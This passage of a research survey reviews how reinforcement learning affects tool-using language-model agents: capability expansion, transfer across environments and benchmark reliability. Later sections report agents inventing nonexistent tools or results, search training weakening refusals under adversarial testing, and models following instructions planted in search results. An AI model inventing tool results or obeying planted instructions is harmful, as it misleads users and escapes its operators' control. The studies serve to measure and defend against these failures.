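However, this comparison changes two things at once, because one model had both tools and training while the other had neither. It shows what tools add, perhaps with help from training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. An untrained model with an interpreter might also solve many of those 79 problems in 256 attempts. The random-oracle proof doesn't address training either, since it assumes the same language model with and without the tool. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites this work as proof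 that equipping models with tools breaks "inherent capability ceilings", which is fair if the gain is attributed to the tools rather than to training.

*ReTool* separates the two factors better, because it tests both a model trained without the interpreter and a fine-tuned model with it. But it reports only average accuracy on a single attempt, so it is unclear whether the weaker versions would do as well with more attempts.

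### Giving every model the same tool

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of training by giving the trained and untrained models the same search tool. It extends pass@k to PASS@($k$, $T$), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most $T$ rounds of tool calls. The limit on rounds matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", because the model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With $T = 1$, it would have to guess either the name or the nationality, and extra attempts would help much less than a second search.

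They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 questions of each of three types:

- maths problems without tools, as a control
- comparison questions, which need two independent searches
- bridge questions, which need two chained searches, as in the film example

Each search returned one paragraph from a collection of ten, two of which contained the relevant facts.

Two versions of the model were trained on the same 200 questions, half comparison and half bridge questions. One learned to imitate a worked example for each question, built from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs hold the evidence. The other learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many of the 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt when the search tool was available.

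| Questions | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions where one search depends on another, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five that the untrained model never solved, and failed one that the untrained model had solved. The model trained by imitation gained three and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, specifically on tasks of this kind.

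### Five questions gained, one lost

That conclusion rests on six questions whose outcome changed, so it could be due to chance. If training had no real effect, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

Independent searches also showed five gains and one loss, yet Zhai and colleagues call that expansion small and the one on chained searches substantial. Pooling the two types gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that training helped with search questions in general, but it weakens the claim that the benefit is specific to chained searches. Part of the gain on independent searches may come from learning when to stop searching. When the limit rose from two searches to five, the untrained model's single-attempt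 accuracy on those questions fell from 31.6% to 18.6%, while the trained model's barely changed.

Other results also suggest that a change of four or five questions could be noise. Imitation raised the maths score by five, although its training data contained no maths. On chained searches, the reinforcement-learning checkpoint from step 850 of 1,000 solved 78 questions, one more than the untrained model. The rest of the gain appeared in the last 150 steps, when the training reward showed no upward trend.

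"Never solved" also only means that all 64 attempts failed. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt fails all 64 about 53% of the time. The study counts an ability as new only if the untrained model can't solve the problem in any number of attempts, which no finite test can establish.

On a single attempt at chained searches, the trained model was slightly *worse* than the untrained one:

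| Attempts | Untrained | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Zhai and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more capable but less reliable. A simpler explanation is that the trained model's searches became a little more varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 14.7 after imitation. Greater variety can lower accuracy on one attempt and raise the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds, as can a higher sampling temperature. Zhai and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout and list testing other temperatures among the most important next steps.

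They also tried to reward exploration directly, with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. That model gained four chained questions and lost three. A problem on the shared computers stopped the run at step 700, so it is not a fair comparison with the full run.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the mechanism is close to the pessimistic view. The untrained model assigned higher probability to the trained model's search queries than to the trained model's reasoning about the results. On the five questions that only the trained model solved, the untrained model often made a good first search and then picked out the wrong name or wrote a poor second query. The trained model tended to copy the right name directly. They describe this as "reweighting" the strategies the model already had, without meaningfully enlarging the set. They count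 a new ability when a question goes from no successes in 64 attempts to at least one, which the support theorem does not rule out.

### Imitation against trial and error

The difference between the two trained models has better statistical support. On chained searches, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the imitation model never solved, while the imitation model solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model never did. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference also fits the drop in variety after imitation training, since a model that keeps trying the same few searches gains less from extra attempts.

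Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both models were trained on the same 200 questions. But the imitation model was trained on one example per question, all written to a fixed pattern, while the other model made about 16,000 attempts. More varied examples might have narrowed the imitation model less. Each method also had only one full training run, and the 2% figure doesn't account for differences between runs.

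Imitation did better than reinforcement learning on independent searches, where it was right on 39.8% of single attempts, against 27.8%. A team that can make only one attempt per question might reasonably prefer imitation for these searches.

Xiong and colleagues trained maths agents that could run Python throughout. Their results fit the pessimistic prediction better, since the gains from training disappeared with more than 16 attempts per question. The search study used a different method and different tasks, so the two results don't directly conflict.

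The search study is also a weak test of long tasks. Both the untrained model and the one trained with reinforcement learning gained little from more than two searches, because the questions needed only two. Training that makes each step more reliable has a limited effect on such short chains, but it could turn a negligible success rate into a useful one when a task needs ten or fifty calls.

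## Generalisation to new tools and new tasks

Most agents will meet tools and requests that were not part of their training. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least four ways of coping with them. Suppose an agent has learned to handle refunds in a shoe shop's order system:

| Kind of generalisation | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, same tools | A new customer asks for a refund | Harder tasks in the training environment |
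| Renamed or reformatted tools | `get_order` becomes `lookup_order`, or calls switch from JSON to plain text | Altered benchmarks and changes of interface |
| Unseen tools | The shop adds a tool for checking warehouse stock | Benchmarks with tools that training left out |
| Other domains | The agent moves to a hospital's booking system | Training in one environment, testing in another |

These changes often happen together. The hospital has different problems, formats and tools as well as a different subject, so we can't tell from a failure there which change caused it.

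### New problems and changed interfaces

The evidence for generalisation is strongest for new problems with the same tools. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. They used five text environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) and BabyAI (a grid world). Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it was trained on the hard tasks.

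There is less evidence about changed interfaces. Training on several call formats and inserted mistakes helped Agentic-DPO on altered tasks, but that method doesn't train on complete new runs. Xi and colleagues report a more worrying result from training on BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step, unlike most of the other environments. The 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, and the researchers think the model had come to depend on the list. This explanation is incomplete, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 15.3 to 28.4.

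### Training in one environment and testing in others

Training in one of these five environments raised the score in that environment by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. Scores in the other four rose by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Across the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment, scores rose in 28 and fell in 12.

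The best transfer came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The score rose because the trained model searched for the key details of a request, while the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box. But the same training lowered the model's ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a training environment predict transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on one of WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld, then tested it on the other three, using three random seeds per experiment. Because the original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld, the results below start from a version fine-tuned on expert ScienceWorld runs and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Changes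 are in percentage points.

| Trained on | Characters per state | Turns per run | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Performance fell in all 12 unfamiliar combinations, but some environments caused smaller drops than others. To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues point to two features of the environment: *state information richness*, measured by the length of the text describing each state, and *planning complexity*, measured by the length of a run. Realism mattered less, since an abstract box-pushing puzzle caused a smaller drop than a simulated household.

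Four environments are too few to establish two causes, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The measure of planning is also doubtful because it counts every failed run as 50 turns. The starting model failed most tasks, so the measure ranks the environments in exactly the order of their initial failure rates.

Another possible explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more. To test this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long. The gain on Sokoban reached 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6. The average loss on the other tasks grew to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the forgetting, but it does seem to matter, because longer training on ScienceWorld also increased the average loss, from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

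The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether training in one environment helps or harms performance in others. For example, ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered that of the fine-tuned Llama model from 38.3 to 30.5. This may be because the Llama model had already been trained on WebShop and could lose specific skills, while Xi and colleagues' model could still gain from general habits such as writing valid actions. The studies also used different model families, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

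### Distractions, warm-up and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested state richness by adding irrelevant text to half the training runs. In ALFWorld, for instance, the agent might read that a monitor is showing a shopping page. The task and the correct actions stay the same.

This raised total success in the unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% according to the paper's formula, though three of the six published percentages are higher than the success rates imply. The result is better evidence than the correlation across four environments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of richness. All the added text was useless, so the model may have learned to ignore distractions rather than to handle detailed states.

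Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped models keep their performance in the environments it covered, but made them lose more in Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Training on Sokoban lowered WebShop success by 56% without fine-tuning first, and by 11% with it. Training on WebShop barely changed Sokoban success without fine-tuning first (12.5% to 12.8%), but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

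Written reasoning also helped preserve other skills. When the fine-tuned model trained on ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning, its WebShop success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it did write it out. Performance on the training task depended much less on written reasoning and was sometimes better without it.

If the new environment is available for training, a more direct solution is to train the model on it. Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop and then on TextCraft. The second stage barely changed its WebShop score (86.5 to 86.3), and its TextCraft score was slightly higher than that of a model trained on TextCraft alone. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of them.

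### The same tool in another subject

Transfer looks better when the tool stays the same. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to use Python on maths problems only, then tested them on three sets of questions from science and other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2, compared with 44.7 for a similar model without this training or any tools. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 62.0 and 51.8. Giving the models without this training an interpreter lowered their scores to 38.7 and 46.6, so they had to learn how to use it.

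The method's reward for valid format and its standard template for calls and answers probably weren't essential, because earlier models trained on maths with Python, such as SimpleTIR, scored nearly as well. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on the same maths without Python, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning. Many of the science questions also involve calculation. The smaller model gained 13.2 points on the broad WebInstruct set but only 3.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

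Training on one subject can also harm performance on another when no tools are involved. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at coding.

### Variety or amount

One response to weak transfer is to train on many more tools. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 373 working tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Its system calls the tools first and then writes a question that the results can answer, so each question is solvable and has a known answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 48,000 successful runs and then trained it with GRPO on 3,200 tasks.

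The average score on nine outside benchmarks rose by 22 points, 16 of them from fine-tuning. By comparison, WebExplorer-8B, which specialises in web research, scored an average of 5.8 points below the untrained model on four benchmarks with specialised tools.

The researchers separated the effect of variety from that of quantity by holding the number of examples at 12,000 and expanding the tools from one domain to four. In a second series, they kept only search and browsing and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The varied data gave better results on the outside benchmarks with a quarter of the examples. Adding new kinds of tools also helped more than recombining the same finance tools.

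Some of this advantage may come from familiar subjects, because the outside tests include finance and medicine. The full model gained 32 points on a finance benchmark with unfamiliar tools, but only about 7 points each on software repair and Toolathlon, which uses 604 tools from 32 applications. Those two tests are also very hard for a model of this size.

Connecting hundreds of real services is laborious, so other researchers have language models write artificial ones. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe a system called SynthAPI that works as follows:

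1. A language model writes an app, such as a shop, with a database and the functions that read or change it.
2. It writes a task and a program that checks whether the task is complete.
3. It fills the database with the records the task needs, plus irrelevant ones.
4. It writes a solution. The system keeps the task only if the check fails before the solution runs and passes afterwards.

They trained 849 models on different mixtures of this data. With 64 to 512 tasks, eight apps worked best, but with 4,096 or more, 64 apps were clearly better. Reusing a task with several databases and adding more irrelevant records also worked better at larger budgets. The benefit of irrelevant records is consistent with the effect of distracting text on the Llama model.

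Let $A$ be the number of apps, $T$ the tasks per app, $S$ the starting databases per task and $D$ the amount of data in each database. The formula they fitted to the average scores is

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T\log_2 T\big)^{\nu},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the fit supplies the remaining constants. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with variety. The second determines how close the model gets to that ceiling as the tasks per app increase. On larger training runs left out of the fit, the average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. However, half of each score comes from new apps made by the same system, so the formula partly predicts success on similar data.

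The results on AppWorld, an outside benchmark of everyday apps, show that amount still matters. The figures are success rates in percent on its harder test set:

| Training data | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 26.4 | 61.5 |
| 32,768 tasks, less varied | 38.4 | 53.0 | 73.8 |
| 32,768 tasks, more varied | 45.0 | 56.2 | 74.1 |
| Full dataset, four passes | 66.4 | 77.0 | 81.5 |

More variety at the same budget added 6.6 points for the smallest model and only 0.3 for the largest. Training longer on the full dataset of about 459,000 tasks added another 21.4 points for the smallest and 7.4 for the largest. All these models learned by imitating successful runs by a stronger model, because reinforcement learning on every mixture would have taken too much compute. The results show which data helps imitation, and the best mixture for reinforcement learning may differ.

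There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a project that improved GRPO training with more than 1,000 artificial environments, and argues that variety determines whether adding environments helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and reports diminishing returns, since going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the second step added fewer environments, so we would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

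The number of tools or environments can also overstate their variety. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) found that more than 75% of the tools in existing datasets only retrieve information. An agent could practise with thousands of these tools without learning to change a record safely. In SynthAPI, about 60% of the functions change data.

Task structure also matters. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on only the 8,545 Davinci-Tool runs that require several connected systems, and it scored 47.2% on MCP-Atlas. Training on the other 21,850 runs gave 31.5%, and training on the full set gave 52.8%. A much larger public dataset, Toucan-1.5M, gave 22.5% with the same model and settings. Dataset size clearly wasn't decisive, though the datasets differ in quality as well as variety.

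### The Reasoning Trap

Unwanted habits can transfer as well. An agent that has learned to solve problems by calling tools may call one that doesn't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests based on 296 tools. Each request needs a particular tool, which the researchers withhold. In one version of the test the agent has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The agent should say that it can't fulfil the request. A language model judges whether it instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

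The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks. The first two columns show how often the model invented or misused a tool, in percent, and the last shows its reward on the training task's validation set.

| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
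| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| + warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| + DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Practice at calling tools isn't the only cause, because training on school maths problems without tools also raised both error rates. The model trained with written reasoning followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before (59.8% against 62.4% on one test), so a general decline in instruction-following is unlikely to explain the errors. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, with no further training, raised its error rate with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%.

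Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is most closely associated with the problem, but the comparison between training with and without written reasoning does not fully isolate its effect. Reward rose by 0.23 for the model trained with reasoning and by only 0.06 for the model trained without it, so the reasoning model may make more errors because it learned more from the training. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt also tells reasoning models to think and then call a function, which may encourage the error.

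To look for a mechanism, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after maths training. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that produced similar activity before training still do so afterwards, with 1 meaning no change. It stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests that needed tools. This shows that the model now processes those requests differently, but not that the change causes invented calls, because any text unlike the training problems might show the same drift.

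They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to distinguish correct responses from invented calls. The classifiers did best on the later layers of the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), where they were a little over 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is therefore real but weak.

The repair used DPO with two kinds of preference pairs. One kind favoured admitting that a tool was missing over inventing its result, and the other favoured calling an available tool over declining to use it. This greatly reduced the errors, but they remained more common than before training, and almost half of the gain in task reward was lost.

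Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but one attempt at repair isn't enough evidence for that. DiaTool-DPO taught a different model to decline more often without making its ordinary calls less accurate. The habit might also be prevented from forming by rewarding the model for making no call when no tool fits, or by using a reward model that judges whether each call is necessary.

Written reasoning preserved skills in unfamiliar environments in a study of tasks that the agent could complete, but was associated with more invented tools in a study of tasks that it couldn't. The findings are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of task.

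### Weaker refusals and contaminated search results

Training for search can also weaken a model's learned refusals. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used PPO and GRPO to train models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmless questions. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before under ordinary conditions, but under adversarial testing they were much more likely to search for harmful information, and the safety score of their queries fell by up to 69.6%.

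The researchers attribute this to a conflict between search training, which rewards queries that closely match the question, and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or redirect some questions. They added a penalty to the reward when the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with harmful queries. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps without lowering accuracy on harmless questions. They tested the models alone, but a deployed system may have other safeguards.

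A search agent must also deal with false or manipulative text in its results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to use the sound evidence and ignore the rest. Each training question came with a fixed set of search results that mixed supporting facts with errors, bad advice or planted instructions. The model earned +1 for a complete, correct answer and −1 for adopting forbidden content or failing to search. Other failures earned 0, and long responses lost reward.

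On 325 test questions, the share of fully successful answers rose from 22.5% before training to 25.5% after training with rewards from fixed rules, and to 26.5% with rewards from a language model that judged the answers. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model also got no better at resisting planted instructions. It followed them in 5.1% of relevant cases before training, 6.5% after training with the rule-based reward and 5.8% after training with the language model judge.

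Even before training, the model gave a correct and complete answer 85% of the time, but most of those responses failed the test because they also contained forbidden content. The test counts such content even in the model's private reasoning, so it may penalise some responses that mention a false claim only to consider it. Each version had only one training run of 130 updates, so longer training or a better reward might raise the success rates more.

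### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

The optimistic reading is that agents learn general skills, such as choosing good search terms or checking a calculation with code, and fail elsewhere mainly because their training was too narrow. The gains that carry over from maths to science support this reading, as do the results from varied tools. If it is right, invented tool calls and weaker refusals would come from gaps in the training data or reward that developers can fill.

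On a pessimistic reading, reinforcement learning mostly adapts a model to its training environment. Gains of more than 40 points in that environment and about three in others fit this view, as does the drop in accuracy on unrelated questions after training on travel tasks with a dense reward. If so, more varied training would help mainly by making the eventual task less unfamiliar, and developers can't anticipate every task.

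The evidence suggests that learned tool use generalises well to new tasks when the tool stays the same, but poorly when an agent trained in a single environment moves to a very different one. Results from training on many tools are encouraging, but they could reflect either general skill or familiarity with similar subjects.

Many of these results come only from small models. The two studies that trained in one environment and tested in others used models of at most 8 billion parameters, as did DIVE and EnvFactory. The work on contaminated search results used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning runs in The Reasoning Trap used a 7-billion-parameter model. The studies of maths transfer and weakened refusals used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the imitation experiments with artificial environments used models of up to about 30 billion.

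Model size had no consistent effect in the studies that varied it. Transfer from maths was slightly larger at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised errors with an irrelevant tool by 20.6 points at 8 billion parameters and by 4.1 points at 32 billion. With no tool, it raised errors by 1.3 points at 8 billion and by 3.7 points at 32 billion.

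## Comparing results across benchmarks

Research groups choose their own tests, starting models and limits on tool use, so two published scores usually come from setups that differ in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues name inconsistent evaluation protocols as one reason systematic comparison is difficult. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know how the test produces it and how large a difference chance alone could cause.

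### What the main tests measure

| Test | What the model does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Solves competition problems, with or without an interpreter | Share of final answers that match, each a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HotpotQA and similar sets | Searches for several facts and combines them | Exact match with a reference answer, or a judge model's verdict |
| BFCL | Writes function calls, or declines to | Comparison with the correct calls or, in multi-turn tasks, the correct final state |
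| τ-bench, τ²-bench | Uses tools to serve a customer played by another language model | Mainly a comparison of the final database with the correct one |
| BrowseComp | Finds an obscure fact on the open web | A judge model compares the short answer with the reference |
| SWE-bench | Fixes a real bug in an open-source project | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |

Benchmarks with the same or similar names can test different things. BFCL began with single calls and later added multi-turn tasks and web search, so overall scores from different versions measure different mixtures of tasks. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web used in BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

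The reported score also depends on how researchers combine attempts. Most papers report average accuracy on one attempt, and some report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. τ-bench introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If a model completes a task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 97% and its pass^4 is 13%.

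### Saturated and withdrawn tests

The AIME no longer separates the strongest models. *AIME 2026*, a published version of this year's test, contains 30 problems, 15 from each of two exams. The best score among the 35 models on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page is 99.2%, but the page lists the software and the evaluator behind that score as "not recorded". Vals AI, which tests models independently, has archived its AIME benchmark because the top models are nearly perfect on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the MathArena project's move to proofs and research-level questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74% on the research questions. The AIME can still separate the 7-billion-parameter models common in research on training methods.

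Models of about 30 billion parameters can still improve a lot on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and on BrowseComp, but Davinci-Tool's model scored close to the maximum on the telecom part of τ²-bench.

Software repair benchmarks have had the most trouble. SWE-bench gives a model the text of a resolved issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model's change must pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The company stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious faults. One problem's tests import a function called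 `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

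OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review then judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. If about 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% is passing some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some of the tests accept incomplete fixes.

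Newer tests are designed to avoid these faults. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code against criteria for acceptance into a project and gives 0 to any solution that fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Rankings can change even between versions of the same benchmark. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 (50.0% against 47.6%) but trailed it on version 2.0 (23.9% against 28.6%).

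### Five systems on one test

Xue and colleagues compare SimpleTIR with four other 7-billion-parameter systems that use Python to solve maths problems. They took most of the other systems' scores from the original reports.

| System | Starting model (all Qwen2.5) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | Instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 30.0 | 78.8 |
| ZeroTIR | Plain base | 39.6 | 25.0 | 80.2 |
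| ToRL | Specialised in maths | 40.2 | 27.9 | 82.2 |
| Bai and colleagues | Specialised in maths | 42.3 | 29.2 | 86.4 |
| SimpleTIR | Plain base | 50.5 | 30.9 | 88.4 |

The table compares complete training recipes. SimpleTIR started from a plain base model and matched or exceeded systems that started from models specialised in maths, so a specialised starting model isn't necessary to reach this level.

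The AIME 2024 column is much less useful for comparing algorithms. ARPO, which branches attempts where the model is uncertain, comes last, and SimpleTIR, which is GRPO with a filter, comes first. ARPO's low score may have little to do with branching, because ARPO also learned to use a search engine and trained on a different set of questions. When Dong and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with ARPO and with GRPO, ARPO did better.

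The training budgets also differ. SimpleTIR initially allowed up to five rounds of code and 16,000 tokens per response, and later raised these limits to ten rounds and 24,000 tokens. ToRL allowed one call per attempt by default. The extra rounds may not explain much of SimpleTIR's lead on the AIME, because Xue and colleagues found that more rounds clearly helped on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2024.

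The scores also depend on which published figure is used. ZeroTIR also reports 50.0% for its 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and ToRL reports 43.3%. These are exactly 15 and 13 problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt per problem, while 39.6 and 40.2 must be averages over several attempts. Xue and colleagues average 32 attempts for their own system, so the averages are the better comparison. Using ZeroTIR's 50.0% instead, SimpleTIR's lead over it would be half a point.

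The best evidence for SimpleTIR's method is therefore its own ablation. With the same starting model and data, dropping attempts that contained a void turn more than doubled the AIME 2024 score.

### How much thirty problems can show

Suppose a test has $n$ problems, the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and researchers average $k$ attempts at each. If the problems are a random sample from all those that might have appeared, the standard error of the average score is

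$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right)}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from randomness in the attempts. More attempts shrink only the second. With 30 problems and an average score of 50%, the results are:

| How the model's success rate varies between problems | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
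| 50% on every problem | 9.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 9.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Always solves half, never solves the rest | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |

Real models probably fall between the last two rows. Averaging 32 attempts gives a precise score for these 30 problems, but a less precise estimate of how the model would do on another year's exam. Reducing the worst-case error to two points would take 625 problems.

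*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives a direct illustration. Its authors tested the same 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on four years of the AIME, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Exam | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| 2024 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 10.6 |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 22.9 | 13.1 |

The estimated benefit of the same training more than doubles from one year's problems to another's, although the years may also differ in difficulty. The gain is 9.3 points when all 120 problems are pooled.

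Scores vary more by chance when a model attempts each problem only once. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing only the seed shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points.

When two systems take the same test, the choice of problems can affect both scores in the same way, so the standard error of their difference can be smaller than their separate errors suggest. SimpleTIR leads ToRL by 10.3 points, or about three problems. If each score has a standard error of 5.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 points if the systems' success rates across problems are uncorrelated and 4.2 points if their correlation is 0.7. The lead is therefore between 1.3 and 2.5 standard errors. A firmer conclusion would require each system's results on each problem, which papers seldom report. The gaps between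 ZeroTIR, ToRL and Bai and colleagues are less than one problem, too small to support any ranking.

On AIME 2025, the five systems score within six points of each other, and ARPO moves from last to second. MATH-500 gives stronger statistical evidence. It has 500 problems, so SimpleTIR's 6.2-point lead over ToRL is nearly three standard errors. However, MATH-500 is also the test with the clearest evidence of having been in the Qwen2.5 models' training data.

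None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs. If a method produces a good model with one seed and a poor one with another, testing the good model more carefully won't reveal that variation.

### Budgets, tools and simulated customers

The limit on tool calls can change which model ranks higher. On Zhai and colleagues' comparison questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning was less accurate than the untrained model when both could search twice, but more accurate when both could search five times. Their measure, PASS@($k$, $T$), includes this limit in the score.

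Benchmark results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the tools, decides what stays in the model's context and retries after errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. How much of the ability comes from each is, according to the survey, an open question. Comparing two trained agents in different harnesses can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

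A search agent's results depend on the collection it searches and the search engine it uses. *Search-R1* searches a copy of Wikipedia, whereas Zhai and colleagues' agents search only ten paragraphs, so accuracy in the two settings isn't comparable even on similar questions. Jin and colleagues found that the engine also affects how often a model learns to search. Pages on the live web change between one paper and the next.

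In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer adds another source of variation. Some simulated customers volunteer more details than others, and some make mistakes. Differences in the customer, the prompt, the call format or the version of the tasks could help explain why Chen and Yuille's untrained model scored so much lower on retail tasks than the one Yuan and colleagues tested. A trained agent's gain over its starting score is more informative than its final score, but a set-up that lowers the starting score also inflates the gain.

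### Faulty answer checkers

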